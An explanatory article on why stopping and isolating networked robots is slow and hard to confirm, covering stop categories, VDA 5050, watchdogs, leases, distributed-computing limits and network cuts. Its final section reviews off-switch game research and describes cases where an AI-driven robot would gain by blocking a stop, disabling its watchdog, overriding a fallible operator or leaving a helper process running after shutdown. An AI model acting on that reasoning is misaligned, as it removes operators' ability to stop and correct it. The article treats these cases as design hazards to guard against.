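# Shutting Down and Isolating Networked Robots: Why It Can Be Slow and Hard to Verify

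## How networked robots are stopped and cut off

A networked robot is a machine that moves under computer control and exchanges data with other computers while it works. Examples include warehouse trucks, delivery robots, robotaxis, drones and walking machines, many of which work in fleets under a central server. Operators sometimes have to intervene quickly, such as when a truck loses track of its position, a part breaks, or a robot starts to thrash about, as one did at a conference in Beijing. People commonly call this "shutting it down", a phrase that covers three different acts.

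A stop ends the robot's hazardous motion but may leave the computers, the radio and even the motors powered. A power-off removes energy from the motors or from the whole machine. Isolation cuts every route by which the robot can exchange data with others. Doing one of these does not bring about the others. A stopped robotic truck can still take orders over the network, so it may drive off again. If only the motors have lost power, the truck's computer can keep sending video. Isolation leaves the battery and motors as they were, and whether the truck halts depends on what its makers programmed it to do when it loses its connection.

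The robot maker Husarion offers an emergency unit that can stop the robot's movement, switch off a device the customer has added, or turn off the entire robot, depending on how switches on an internal circuit board are set. Two robots of the same model may therefore respond differently to the same button, and Husarion urges owners to test their settings before they need them.

### The path of a stop order

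For example, a supervisor monitoring a wheeled robot that carries pallets around a warehouse might see something wrong on the screen and click "stop". The command goes to the fleet server, which sends a radio message to the computer on the robot. That computer instructs the motor controller, which brakes the wheels.

A stop order can go wrong when the operator issues it. According to RoverNexus' *Stop a Robot*, an instruction page for fleet-management software, a user needs permission to stop robots, and the "Stop All" button stops only the fleet currently selected. A supervisor who has the wrong fleet selected would stop the wrong robots.

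European standards require every driverless industrial truck to have an emergency stop function, but in practice one broken robot or fallen object can bring a whole fleet to a standstill, as Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen (2026) point out in *No Need to Stop the Fleet*. They propose closing off a small "dead zone" around the robot or object. Robots whose routes cross the zone either drive on and stop once they enter it or, if they are far enough away, go around it, while the rest keep working. The proof that the detouring robots will not collide assumes that communication delay is negligible, and the three researchers note that a physical fleet would need a larger safety margin.

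The server and robot need a common format for the order. One such format is VDA 5050, which the German car industry association VDA publishes with the engineering association VDMA. VDA (2026) presents it as a way to run different makes of robot from a single control system. The specification, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), is voluntary and explicitly not a safety standard. Messages pass through a broker, a relay server that forwards them to the machines subscribed to them. To save traffic, VDA assigns pause and cancel commands to the lowest delivery grade, "best effort", in which the sender transmits once and gets no receipt. VDA therefore describes cancelling an order as unreliable. The next grade up would give the server a receipt, but it would come from the broker and so would not confirm that the robot had received the command.

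Once a worker has switched a robot to manual mode, the VDA rules bar the fleet server from sending it any command, even a pause, so someone beside the robot has to stop it.

The stop order must then cross a radio link, which can have dead spots, interference and congestion. Robots can cause some of the congestion themselves. *When Discovery Becomes a Storm* (2026) examines ROS 2, a software framework for robots, whose programs have to find one another over the network before they can exchange data. When many programs do this at once, periodic messages that check for missing data compete with the data itself. A stop order sent on the same channel would have to compete with both.

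A robot may fail to brake at once because its onboard computer has frozen, but this can also happen when the computer is working perfectly. After a VDA cancel command, a robot that follows fixed lines may continue to the next feasible node, or suitable point on its route. Any task that the robot's makers have marked as impossible to cancel also runs to the end. The pause command ends automatic driving without waiting for a node, although tasks that do not allow pausing continue. A supervisor who chooses "cancel" over "pause" may therefore let the robot drive farther without knowing it.

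The motor controller and brakes act last, and physics limits how quickly they can stop the robot. *A3P5 NEMESIS Integrated Rover Design for Environmental Reconnaissance and Robotic Sampling* (2026) combines the command delay, the braking distance and a geometric allowance to estimate the clearance a robot needs. This is roughly d = vt + v²/2a + c, where v is the robot's speed, t the delay, a the deceleration and c the allowance. At 1.5 metres per second, every tenth of a second of delay adds 15 centimetres. The deceleration has to be measured on the actual floor and slope, because the specification of an unloaded motor will overstate it. The design also has separate software and hardware stops. The software stop can regulate the braking, while the hardware circuit interrupts the energy supply and needs a deliberate reset.

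That hardware circuit is the usual basis of an emergency stop, which a person triggers deliberately, usually with a button, and which stays in force until reset. Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 User Guide* (2023), for a wheeled transport robot, lists parts for both paths. The robot has a computer and a motor controller board, and also a safety PLC (a small industrial computer reserved for safety functions) with contactors (heavy electrical switches). In a layout like this, pressing the robot's own button can stop it without the fleet server, the radio or the main computer.

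An emergency stop can travel by radio too. García, Barber and Salichs, in *Design and Development of a Wireless Emergency Start and Stop System*, built a handheld button whose receiver operates relays in the robot's motor supply, independently of the main control. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, used a fixed button at Siemens that signals a safety PLC, which communicates over Wi-Fi with a humanoid's onboard computer. Their safety protocol numbers every message, adds an error-checking code and runs a timer, so the Wi-Fi equipment does not have to be trustworthy. If a message does not arrive in time, the robot comes to a standstill. The onboard computer is the weak point because it is ordinary hardware without a safety rating.

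### Stop categories and the safe state

Engineers sort stops by what happens to the power, using classes from the standard IEC 60204-1. The pallet robot can illustrate all of them.

A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* classes this as an uncontrolled stop. Unless mechanical brakes engage, a truck coasts, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of a machine's working area until it stops coasting. A robot arm can leave its programmed path because each joint brakes as fast as it can, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*.

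A category 1 stop keeps the power on long enough to brake, then cuts it. The truck slows in a straight line with its pallet still in place, but the stop depends on the motor controller working until the braking is done.

A category 2 stop also brakes under power but leaves the power on afterwards. wenglor's *Stop Category* rules it out for shutdown when there is danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode. To someone on the warehouse floor, a pause from the fleet server looks much like a category 2 stop, since the truck stands still, ready to resume.

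The category that suits a machine depends on its safe state, the condition it should enter when something goes wrong. For a pallet truck on a level floor, the safe state is standing still without power. But Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* cautions that the company's legged robot drops if it abruptly loses motor power, and recommends letting it settle first. A humanoid standing in balance has an active safe state, which it must use power and computation to hold.

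### What a robot does when the link goes silent

A robot with its own map, sensors and route planner can navigate without outside input. Under VDA 5050, the server releases the route in stretches, and a robot that loses its connection keeps its order and drives to the last released node. The server cannot take back a released stretch and is supposed to assume that the robot has already driven that far. If a robotic pallet truck has 40 metres of released route ahead when someone unplugs the Wi-Fi, it may well drive all 40 before stopping.

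Other robots rely on a server to compute their wheel speeds and send them many times a second. If the connection is cut, the wheels stop as long as the motor controller treats each command as expired after a set time. Without an expiry time, the controller may keep applying the last speed it received, which is dangerous and avoidable.

The standard remedy combines a heartbeat with a watchdog. A heartbeat is a short message sent at fixed intervals to show that a link and its sender still work. A watchdog is a timer that triggers a stop when heartbeats cease. It runs on the robot because it has to work when no order can get through. *Sharing the Load* (2025) describes two rovers that carry cargo together and exchange heartbeats in both directions. If 200 milliseconds pass without one, both rovers make a soft stop. Each heartbeat also carries a time stamp, so one that arrives more than 200 milliseconds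 late is treated as missing.

A recently received message is weak evidence that the sender is still running, because a buffer may be replaying old messages after a crash. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* addresses this by sending a number with every exchange. The controlling program must reply with the same number with all its bits flipped, and a wrong reply does not reset the timer. The motors may have power only while every registered program has checked in within a configurable time limit. For the one kind of program whose link the robot's firmware verifies, that limit can be as high as 65,530 seconds, a little over 18 hours, which is far too long for a watchdog to stop the robot when it matters.

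A watchdog can also do more than stop the wheels. In an example from Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, the robot logs the loss of contact after 10 seconds, starts retracing its route after 15, shuts off motor power after 25 and turns itself off after 60. An isolated robot with these settings would keep motor power for the first 25 seconds and walk for part of that time. The robot can operate without any such policy, and since version 3.3 of its software it can also run without the E-Stop service. Whether cutting the link stops the robot therefore depends on how the customer set it up.

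With short timers, even a brief radio interruption stops a robot. Letting robots restart by themselves makes these stops less disruptive. In the pressing plant modelled in *Integration of 5G and Industrial Digital Models* (2026), two vehicles report their positions to each other over a 5G network. A vehicle stops when the other's reports cease for a set "survival time", and moves again once they have arrived at the normal rate for a set period. This scheme is sensible for avoiding collisions but unsuitable for keeping a suspect machine stopped.

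### The links and who controls them

Isolation means cutting all of a robot's links, and they rarely belong to one party.

| Link | Typical use | Who controls it | How to cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi | Indoor fleets | The site owner, through the access points | Switch off the access points or block the robot |
| Cellular | Outdoor robots, some factories | A mobile operator, or the site owner on a private network | Have the operator suspend the SIM, or shut down the private network |
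| Bluetooth | Handheld controllers, set-up by phone | Whoever holds the paired device | Disable the radio on the robot, or move out of range |
| Robot-to-robot radio | Convoys and swarms | The robots' own software and whoever configures it | Disable the radio on each robot |
| Satellite | Ships, aircraft, remote sites | The satellite operator | Have the operator suspend the terminal |

A warehouse manager can switch off the building's Wi-Fi in about a minute but can't switch off the public mobile network. If a robotic pallet truck also has a SIM card, perhaps so that its manufacturer can service it remotely, turning off the Wi-Fi stops the warehouse from commanding the truck but doesn't stop the manufacturer.

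### Four levels of confirmation

When a supervisor clicks "stop", success can mean that the order was sent, that the robot received it, that the robot stopped, or that it remains stopped. Each of these takes more evidence to confirm than the one before.

The "Stop All" button in the RoverNexus manual is an example of the lowest level. After an operator clicks it, a confirmation shows that the stop command was sent to all robots in the fleet. According to the same page, the button halts every robot in the selected fleet. Perhaps it nearly always does, but the confirmation would look the same if half of them had been out of radio range.

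The sender needs a reply to know that a message arrived. The wireless button that García and colleagues built uses a two-way radio to get one, and in 62 trials the message and its acknowledgement together took about 14 milliseconds. The acknowledgement shows only that the packet arrived, not that the relay opened or the wheels stopped.

Evidence that a robot has actually stopped has to come from the robot's own report of its motion. Under the VDA rules, a pause command counts as "finished" only when the robot is not moving, and the definition of moving includes the lifting gear as well as the wheels. This is a much better signal, but it comes from the software and sensors of the robot whose behavior is in doubt, and a robot that has lost track of its own motion may wrongly report a standstill. The broker's announcement of a broken connection does not show that the robot has stopped either,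 because a robot that drops off the network unexpectedly may still be driving to its last released node. VDA tells fleet servers not to use that announcement to check a robot's health.

A single message cannot establish that a robot will stay stopped. Either something has to hold the robot still, or it has to keep sending reports. VDA requires a status message whenever the robot starts or stops driving, and otherwise at least every 30 seconds. These messages are also sent at best effort, so they can be lost. If the message about a restart and any that follow it are lost, the server's information can be 30 seconds out of date, and a truck moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 45 metres in that time. A manual pause may not hold the robot either, because a command from the server can release a robot that somebody paused with a button on its side, if the owner has configured it that way. In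 Ding and colleagues' humanoid cell, by contrast, the stop stays latched until a person clears the cause and acknowledges it at the control panel.

A full shutdown is harder to undo, because VDA 5050 has no command to start the robot again. But the shutdown command works only on an idle robot, so the server must first succeed in cancelling the current order. After shutting down, the robot stops sending reports. The server can then distinguish it from a robot whose radio has failed only by the last connection message on record, which is "offline" after a shutdown and "connection broken" after a radio failure.

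## What distributed-computing theory says about confirming a stop

An operator can ask a robot to acknowledge a stop order, but the acknowledgement crosses the same unreliable link as the order. Computer scientists worked through this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for databases and file servers. Their proofs show which doubts a better design can remove and which are unavoidable.

### The operator, the robot and the last message

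Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber described the difficulty in 1975, and Gray (1978), in *Notes on data base operating systems*, retold it as a story about two generals. The generals camp on separate hills and can win only by attacking together, but their messengers may die crossing the valley. In the version Anderson and Woos teach in *Two-phase commit*, a general who attacks alone loses his army.

The same problem can arise in a factory. Suppose a robot carries hot castings. It should stand still only if a worker is coming to unload it, and a worker should approach only if it is standing still. The operator decides whether to send the worker, the robot's software controls whether it stops, and the radio between them sometimes drops messages.

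The operator sends the message "stop, a worker is coming". The message may have been lost, so the operator can't send the worker yet. The robot receives it and replies that it is ready to stop. If the reply is lost, no worker will come, so the robot can't stop yet either. The operator receives the reply and confirms it, but the confirmation may not have arrived, in which case the robot is still driving. However many messages they exchange, the sender of the latest one can't tell whether it arrived.

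No exchange of messages can guarantee that the worker sets out if and only if the robot stops when any message may be lost. If some procedure could, there would be a run in which n messages arrive, the worker sets out and the robot stops. Consider a second run that is the same except that message n is lost and nothing gets through after it. The sender of message n sees no difference and acts as before, so the receiver must also act as before to stay in step. Both therefore still act when only n − 1 messages arrive. Repeating the argument for each earlier message leads to a run in which the worker sets out and the robot stops although no message has arrived. Such a robot would also stop when the operator had ordered nothing. The original problem excludes this outcome because, as *A computer scientist looks at game theory* notes, the generals have no initial plan to attack.

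Dahlin points out in lecture notes for a computer-systems course that the guarantee is impossible even if every message gets through and no machine crashes. The possibility of a lost message is enough to rule it out, because the two sides cannot tell at the time that every message arrived.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proves that messages cannot produce common knowledge when their delivery is not guaranteed. In the paper, a machine or person knows a fact only if the fact is true and can be established from the knower's own history, meaning its starting information and what it has since received or observed. Once the robot has stopped and its report has arrived, both the robot and the operator know about the stop, but the robot does not yet know that the operator knows. A reply from the operator would settle that, but the operator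 would not know whether the reply had arrived. Each message that arrives adds one layer of knowledge about what the other side knows, and common knowledge requires every layer, of which there are infinitely many.

The Two Generals argument shows that an operator and a robot cannot reach common certainty about a stop over a lossy link. The order can still arrive and the brakes can still work, and one truthful report is enough for the operator to learn that the robot has stopped. Repeated attempts can make it very likely that such a report gets through.

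The robot with the castings is a special case because stopping alone does harm. An ordinary pallet truck that stops without anyone noticing loses only some working time, so it should brake on the first order it receives, without waiting for confirmation from the operator. The operator must keep people out of the aisle until the truck reports that it has stopped. Two messages, the order and the report, are enough. A designer can still recreate the generals' problem by accident, for example by making the robot complete an "are you sure?" exchange before it brakes.

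The limit does matter when robots have to stop together. Halpern and Moses showed that exactly simultaneous action requires common knowledge, so machines on a lossy radio link cannot guarantee that they will act at the same instant. They can aim to act within a bounded time of each other, which is a weaker requirement. The two cargo-carrying rovers in *Sharing the Load* do this with timers that limit how long either one can keep driving after losing contact, and their cargo has to tolerate the gap between their stops.

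### Why silence is ambiguous

A robot that sends nothing may have stopped. It may also be driving with a broken radio, or its reports may be queued in the network.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that when nothing is known about timing, no procedure can guarantee that a group of computers will ever settle a yes-or-no question if even one of them may halt without warning. In their model, messages always arrive, correctly and exactly once, but there is no limit on how long they take or how slowly a computer may run. The computers have no synchronized clocks and cannot use time-outs. The proof assumes that a dead computer looks the same as a slow one, and this assumption is what matters most to someone watching a robot.

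Suppose a warehouse truck's computer freezes at 3:00 on Monday and the truck stops in the aisle. On Tuesday the truck drives normally, but the network holds back all its reports from 3:00 onwards. At 3:01 the operator's screen looks the same on both days, so any rule for deciding from the screen whether the truck has stopped will be wrong on one of them. Waiting until 3:10 helps only if the network is guaranteed not to hold a report for ten minutes.

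A guaranteed maximum delay would remove part of the doubt. If reports leave every second and always arrive within two, more than three seconds of silence means the truck has stopped sending them. But radio links also lose messages, and a truck that sends nothing may still be moving. Even perfect crash detection would not prove that the truck had stopped, because a "crashed" process in this literature is one that has stopped computing, and a truck can keep rolling after its computer crashes if its speed commands never expire.

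Fischer and colleagues wrote that their theorem does not show such problems to be unsolvable in practice, but that it shows a need for models with more realistic assumptions about timing. An emergency stop can avoid the theorem's limits because one robot can brake without the agreement of the others, but a fleet whose robots had to vote before halting would be subject to them. A stop function should also avoid the "window of vulnerability" that Fischer and colleagues describe in the procedures databases then used to agree on a transaction, an interval in which one unreachable computer can keep all the others waiting indefinitely.

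Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996) examines what a group of computers can do with information about crashes that is sometimes wrong. A failure detector keeps a list of processes it suspects have crashed, and it can revise that list at any time. Completeness means that every process that crashes is eventually suspected. Accuracy limits how often working processes are suspected. A detector can easily achieve completeness alone by suspecting every process, or accuracy alone by suspecting none. The paper proves that processes can reach agreement even with a detector that makes infinitely many mistakes, as long as most of the processes work and the detector eventually stops suspecting at least one working process for good.

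They also outline the usual way to build one, in which every process regularly sends an "is-alive" message. If a message is overdue, the receiver suspects the sender. If the message then arrives, the receiver drops the suspicion and allows more time in future. A fleet server that lists robots as disconnected does much the same job, so its list is also a hint that may be wrong.

Allowing more time after each false alarm is sensible for a server's display but would be a bad rule for the watchdog on a robot, because each false alarm would push back the time by which the robot is certain to have stopped.

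Chandra and Toueg describe how Isis, an older toolkit for programs spread over several computers, expelled a suspected process from its groups even if the process was healthy, and so made the suspicion true. A watchdog timer treats a robot similarly. It cannot distinguish an absent operator from a few dropped radio messages, so it stops the robot in both cases. Each premature time-out in Isis removed a working process, and enough of them could bring down the whole system, so its designers set the time-out at more than ten seconds. A truck moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 metres in ten seconds, so mobile robots usually need shorter timers, and their owners have to accept more false stops.

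### Permission to move that expires

Removing the messages one by one led to a robot that stops without having received any. Acting without a message would be absurd for a general, but a robot can be designed to stop this way if it needs messages to move rather than to stop.

*Common knowledge revisited* states Halpern and Moses's theorem with an exception. When message delivery is not guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would also be common knowledge without any communication. Facts that engineers build into the machines beforehand can meet that condition. One example is the rule that a robot stops if it receives no message for two seconds. An operator who knows this rule can stop the robot by sending nothing.

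Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, developed the idea for file servers. A lease gives its holder specified rights over something for a limited time. In their example, a workstation fetches a program from the server with a ten-second lease and may use its copy without asking the server until the lease runs out. Anyone who wants to replace the program on the server must wait until each leaseholder has agreed or its lease has run out. An unreachable machine can therefore delay the change for a few seconds but cannot block it.

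For a robot, the lease grants the right to move instead of the right to use a file. The fleet server renews the lease while all is well and withholds the next renewal when an operator wants the robot to stop. Heartbeats monitored by a watchdog are a lease of this kind.

Gray and Cheriton contrast their method with the later version of the Andrew file system, which in effect granted leases that never expired. If the server lost contact with a workstation, it let changes to files go ahead anyway, and the workstation could keep using outdated files until its next check, up to ten minutes later. A robot without a watchdog in effect has a lease on movement that never expires. The route that a VDA 5050 server releases to a robot is an intermediate case, because it limits how far the robot can go but not when. A truck stuck behind a parked forklift for an hour could still drive the rest of its released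 route afterwards.

With a proper lease, an operator can calculate when the robot must have stopped. Let L be the length of the lease and t₀ the time when the server sends its last renewal. If the robot started timing when the renewal arrived, a message delayed by a minute would let it drive until a minute after t₀ + L. It is safer for the robot to request each renewal and count L from when it sent the request. The robot sends the request before the server answers it, so the lease ends by t₀ + L, however slow the network is. The answer must repeat a number from the request, or an old answer could pass for a new one. Boston Dynamics' exchange of numbers gives the same kind of protection.

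The robot's clock may run slow. If it loses a fraction ρ of the time, L seconds on that clock last L/(1 − ρ) real seconds. The controller then needs a time r to notice the expiry and start braking, and braking from speed v at a steady deceleration a takes v/a. The latest stopping time is therefore

t₀ + L/(1 − ρ) + r + v/a.

For example, suppose a truck has a two-second lease, a clock that loses one part in 10,000 and a reaction time of 0.05 seconds, and it brakes from 1.5 metres per second at 1 metre per second squared. It stops about 3.55 seconds after the last renewal, having travelled at most 4.2 metres. The lease accounts for 2 seconds of that time, braking for 1.5 seconds and clock drift for 0.2 milliseconds.

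The operator's clock matters too, because if it runs fast, the operator would announce the stop too early. Gray and Cheriton identify the same two dangerous errors, a server clock that runs fast and a client clock that runs slow. The opposite errors would only make a robot stop sooner than necessary. The clocks do not have to show the same time, as long as their drift has a known limit.

The lease length L has a lower limit. Part of the lease has already passed by the time a renewal reaches the robot, and if the round trip takes longer than L, no time is left and the robot would never move. Gray and Cheriton's formula for the usable part of a lease subtracts the message time and an allowance for clock error from L, with a minimum of zero.

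The calculation also assumes that t₀ was the last renewal. Any delay before the operator's decision reaches the server must be added. A standby fleet server could cause a worse problem if it lost contact with the main server, took over, and renewed the leases that the main server was withholding. In an example of Gray's that Dr. Dobb's published, the phone line between two working computers breaks, each treats the other as down, and both start paying out money as the one in charge. Gray's remedy needs at least three computers. Gray and Cheriton note that a server that has crashed must honor the leases it granted before the crash, most simply by waiting for the length of the longest one. A fleet server that has lost its records would have to allow that long, plus braking time, for every robot to stop.

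With a lease, the operator can conclude that the robot has stopped without receiving any message from it. Gray and Cheriton saw the ability to "draw conclusions after a passage of time, possibly in the absence of communication" as a general principle with uses well beyond files. But the conclusion holds only if the robot's timer works and the motors respond to it. A timer running at half speed stretches a two-second lease to four seconds, and a timer that hangs never ends the lease. Software may fail to act on the expiry, or a relay may stick. Gray and Cheriton explicitly exclude clock failure and some other "Byzantine" faults, in which a component does arbitrary wrong things. If the robot's main computer is suspect, the timer needs its own circuit with its own control over the motors, and someone has to test it from time to time. A humanoid with an active safe state needs its computer to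 keep working after the lease expires.

### What repetition can do for a fleet

Repeating a stop order does no harm, because a robot that has already stopped stays stopped. Repetition is therefore the obvious way to deal with lost messages, and how well it works depends on why the messages are lost.

Suppose an operator sends a stop order to 4,000 robots, and each exchange of order and acknowledgement has a 5% chance of failing, independent of the others. After one try, about 200 robots are unconfirmed. The operator tries those again, and about 10 remain. After a third try, an average of 0.5 remain unconfirmed, and there is roughly a two-in-five chance that at least one does.

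An unconfirmed robot may already have stopped. If orders and acknowledgements get lost equally often, about half of the 200 unconfirmed robots received the first order and only their replies went missing, but the operator can't tell which ones.

Now suppose that 40 of the 4,000 robots are out of coverage, perhaps in a lift or behind a steel door, while the other 3,960 behave as before.

| Tries | Unconfirmed, all robots in coverage | Unconfirmed, 40 robots out of coverage |
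|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 238 |
| 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 40.5 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 40 |

The first try hardly reveals the difference, because a 6% loss rate alone could explain 238 failures. The second try reveals it, because 50 robots remain when a 6% loss rate should leave about 14. An operator who sees the count level off should stop repeating the order and find out where the remaining robots are. If those robots hold leases, they will stop anyway, and the operator can calculate when.

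Leases in turn produce false stops. Suppose the same 4,000 robots work around the clock with a heartbeat every 100 milliseconds, and 1% of heartbeats are lost, again independently. Each robot expects 864,000 heartbeats a day, so the fleet expects about 3.5 billion. The chance of losing three particular consecutive heartbeats is 0.01³, or one in a million. If the robots stop after three misses, the fleet makes about 3,500 false stops a day. If they stop after four, it makes about 35 a day, and after five, about one every three days. Each additional miss divides the false stops by 100 but delays a real stop by a tenth of a second, or another 15 centimetres of travel, so waiting for five misses seems worthwhile on these numbers.

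Real losses tend to come in bursts. When a truck drives behind a metal rack, or its radio switches between access points, several heartbeats in a row can be lost for the same reason. If the average loss is still 1%, but each lost heartbeat has a one-half chance of being followed by another, a typical burst is only two heartbeats long. Even so, stopping after three misses now causes about 4.3 million false stops a day across the fleet, more than 1,000 per robot. Waiting for five misses reduces this to 1.1 million, a factor of 4, compared with a factor of 10,000 when losses were independent. To get back to one false stop every few days, the robots would have to wait for about 27 misses, and a truck would travel about four metres before it started to brake.

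An average loss rate is therefore almost useless for choosing a time-out. The designer needs the distribution of gap lengths, measured on the actual site with the robots moving. Bursts also make repeating an order less effective than the average loss rate suggests, because three orders sent within half a second of each other can all be lost in the same one-second blackout. Spacing them out helps. Some bursts affect many robots at once. When an access point restarts, every robot that depends on it loses its heartbeats in the same second, and a whole section of the warehouse stops together.

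### Isolation as cutting a graph

A network can be drawn as a graph, with a point for every robot, server, access point and telephone, and a line for every link over which two of them can exchange data. To isolate a group of robots, an operator has to remove every line between the group and everything else. Mathematicians call this set of lines a cut. Removing most of them achieves very little, because one remaining line is enough to carry messages in or out.

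In a hypothetical warehouse, 50 robots use the building's Wi-Fi and can also exchange messages with one another by radio. One of them has a SIM card. When the manager switches off the Wi-Fi, the other 49 lose their only direct link to the outside, but all 50 stay online if the robot with the SIM card forwards messages.

Menger's theorem, a standard result about graphs, says that the smallest number of links you must cut to separate two points equals the largest number of routes between them that share no link. If a robot can reach its manufacturer by three entirely separate routes, isolating it from the manufacturer takes at least three cuts. The theorem applies to the links that actually exist, which may include some missing from the site's network diagram.

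The number of links to cut also depends on what the operator wants to separate. Keeping the 50 robots from communicating with the outside world takes two measures, one for the Wi-Fi and one for the SIM card. Keeping them from communicating with each other is harder, since 50 robots that are all within radio range have 1,225 links between them. Switching off each robot's radio is easier than cutting each link, because it takes 50 actions and removes all the links, provided that every radio really goes off.

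If the robots hold leases, a complete cut also stops them, because renewals can no longer arrive. If a relay survives the cut, it can still carry renewals. This doesn't matter if the server has stopped issuing them. But leases only protect against missing messages, so an intruder who controls the server could keep the robots running by sending renewals through the relay, even if the cut was meant to protect the robots from that server.

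Cutting all of the robots' links also prevents them from reporting that they have stopped. An operator who has time should therefore order the stop and collect the reports before cutting the links. Silence after the cut is only weak evidence that the links are gone, because an idle link looks the same.

The graph also changes as the robots move. A robot with no connection can store data, drive to a loading bay where it picks up a signal, and send the data from there. Data can therefore leave an isolated group even if there is no unbroken route to the outside at any single moment. If the fleet can still move, the cut has to hold for as long as the isolation is meant to last.

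## Whether an AI-controlled robot would allow a stop: models and trials

A warehouse truck that follows a released route can only carry out a stop order or fail to. Some robots now take their instructions from an AI model, which may have other options, such as blocking the order, if it can also change the software on the robot's computer. Theorists have worked out when such a program would score better by blocking a stop, and since 2025 researchers have tested whether language models do so.

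In this literature, an agent "prefers" an option when it calculates a higher value for that option. The word does not imply feelings or a wish to survive. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on simply because it can't fetch coffee while it is off.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision by a robot and one by a human. The robot moves first and can take an action at once without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's goal is to get the best result for the human, but it is unsure how much the action is worth to her.

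Suppose a robot is about to take a shortcut through a loading bay. With probability 0.6 the shortcut saves time and is worth +10, and with probability 0.4 it blocks a lorry and is worth −10. The operator can see which will happen. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the operator allows the good shortcut and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does best by letting the operator switch it off, even though the shortcut is probably fine.

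Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally if the human always makes the choice that is better for her. Waiting is then never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. If U is the value of the action to the human, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }.

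In the example, these two quantities are 6 and 4, so the advantage is 4, the difference between waiting (6) and acting (2).

The argument works because the human's decision is evidence about whether the action is good. A lightning strike that cuts the power provides no such evidence, since it interrupts good and bad actions alike. If such a fault would stop the shortcut half the time, the shortcut would be worth 1 instead of 2, and the robot would have a reason to protect itself against the fault. A watchdog that stops the robot after a few lost heartbeats also interrupts good and bad actions alike. A program that reasoned like the robot in the game could therefore defer to its operator and still have good reason to disable its watchdog, so the watchdog has to be out of its reach.

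### Fallible operators and lost orders

People also press the off switch by mistake, or fail to press it when they should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler should not have access to an off switch.

Suppose the operator in the shortcut example makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the shortcut is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting as long as the operator is wrong less than 40% of the time. More generally, if the robot gives the shortcut a probability p of being good, with the same stakes of +10 and −10, waiting beats acting when p < 1 − e, so the robot waits only if its confidence in the shortcut is lower than the operator's reliability. A robot that is 99% certain the shortcut is good would override an operator who is right 95% of the time, even if its certainty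 came from a faulty map and someone needed to stop it.

The original paper uses a more realistic model, in which the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains from waiting when it is uncertain and the human's choices track the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

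In the simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence justified waited more readily for the human's decision but produced less value, so designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. In the game, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide.

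In the original game, waiting is free and every order arrives, but a radio link can lose orders. As an illustration, suppose the link loses a stop order with probability λ and the robot takes silence as consent. This matters only if the shortcut is bad, in which case the robot goes ahead with probability λ and loses 10. Waiting is therefore worth 6 − 4λ. If waiting also reduces the payoff by c, it beats acting only when 4(1 − λ) > c. The robot would then wait for any c below 4 if the link were perfect, but only for c below 2 if the link lost half the orders.

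The robot could instead go ahead only after receiving permission, like a robot that needs a lease to move. If the link loses a permission with probability λ, waiting is worth 6 − 6λ before subtracting any loss from the delay. Treating silence as consent is worth more, 6 − 4λ, so a robot that maximizes expected value would do that with these stakes. If the bad outcome were −100, treating silence as consent would be worth 6 − 40λ, and the permission rule would be far better. The right default therefore depends on how bad the harm is, and a robot that underestimates the harm could choose the wrong one. This is a good reason for engineers to build the default into the safety system instead of leaving it to the AI.

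Later papers modify the off-switch game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts it as a game of incomplete information. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticizes that version for modelling an irrational human as seeking the worst result for herself, and instead uses a game in which the better-informed player sends a message. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the robot explicit options to block or cause its own shutdown, and calls for designs in which blocking is always the worse choice once a human has ordered the shutdown.

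*Human Control* (2023) distinguishes an AI's decision to obey a shutdown order from the shutdown itself, which is complete only when any subagents have shut down too. On a real robot, the main program could obey the order while a helper program it started earlier keeps sending speed commands to the wheels.

### When the robot and the operator see different things

In the original game, the operator knows everything the robot knows. A real supervisor may know the delivery schedule but not what is behind the next pallet. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side has information the other lacks.

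In their main example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that suits only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
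|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human has to decide without knowing which code the assistant has. On version 1.0 the average payoff is −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is +2, so she agrees. The average payoff over the four cases is 1.

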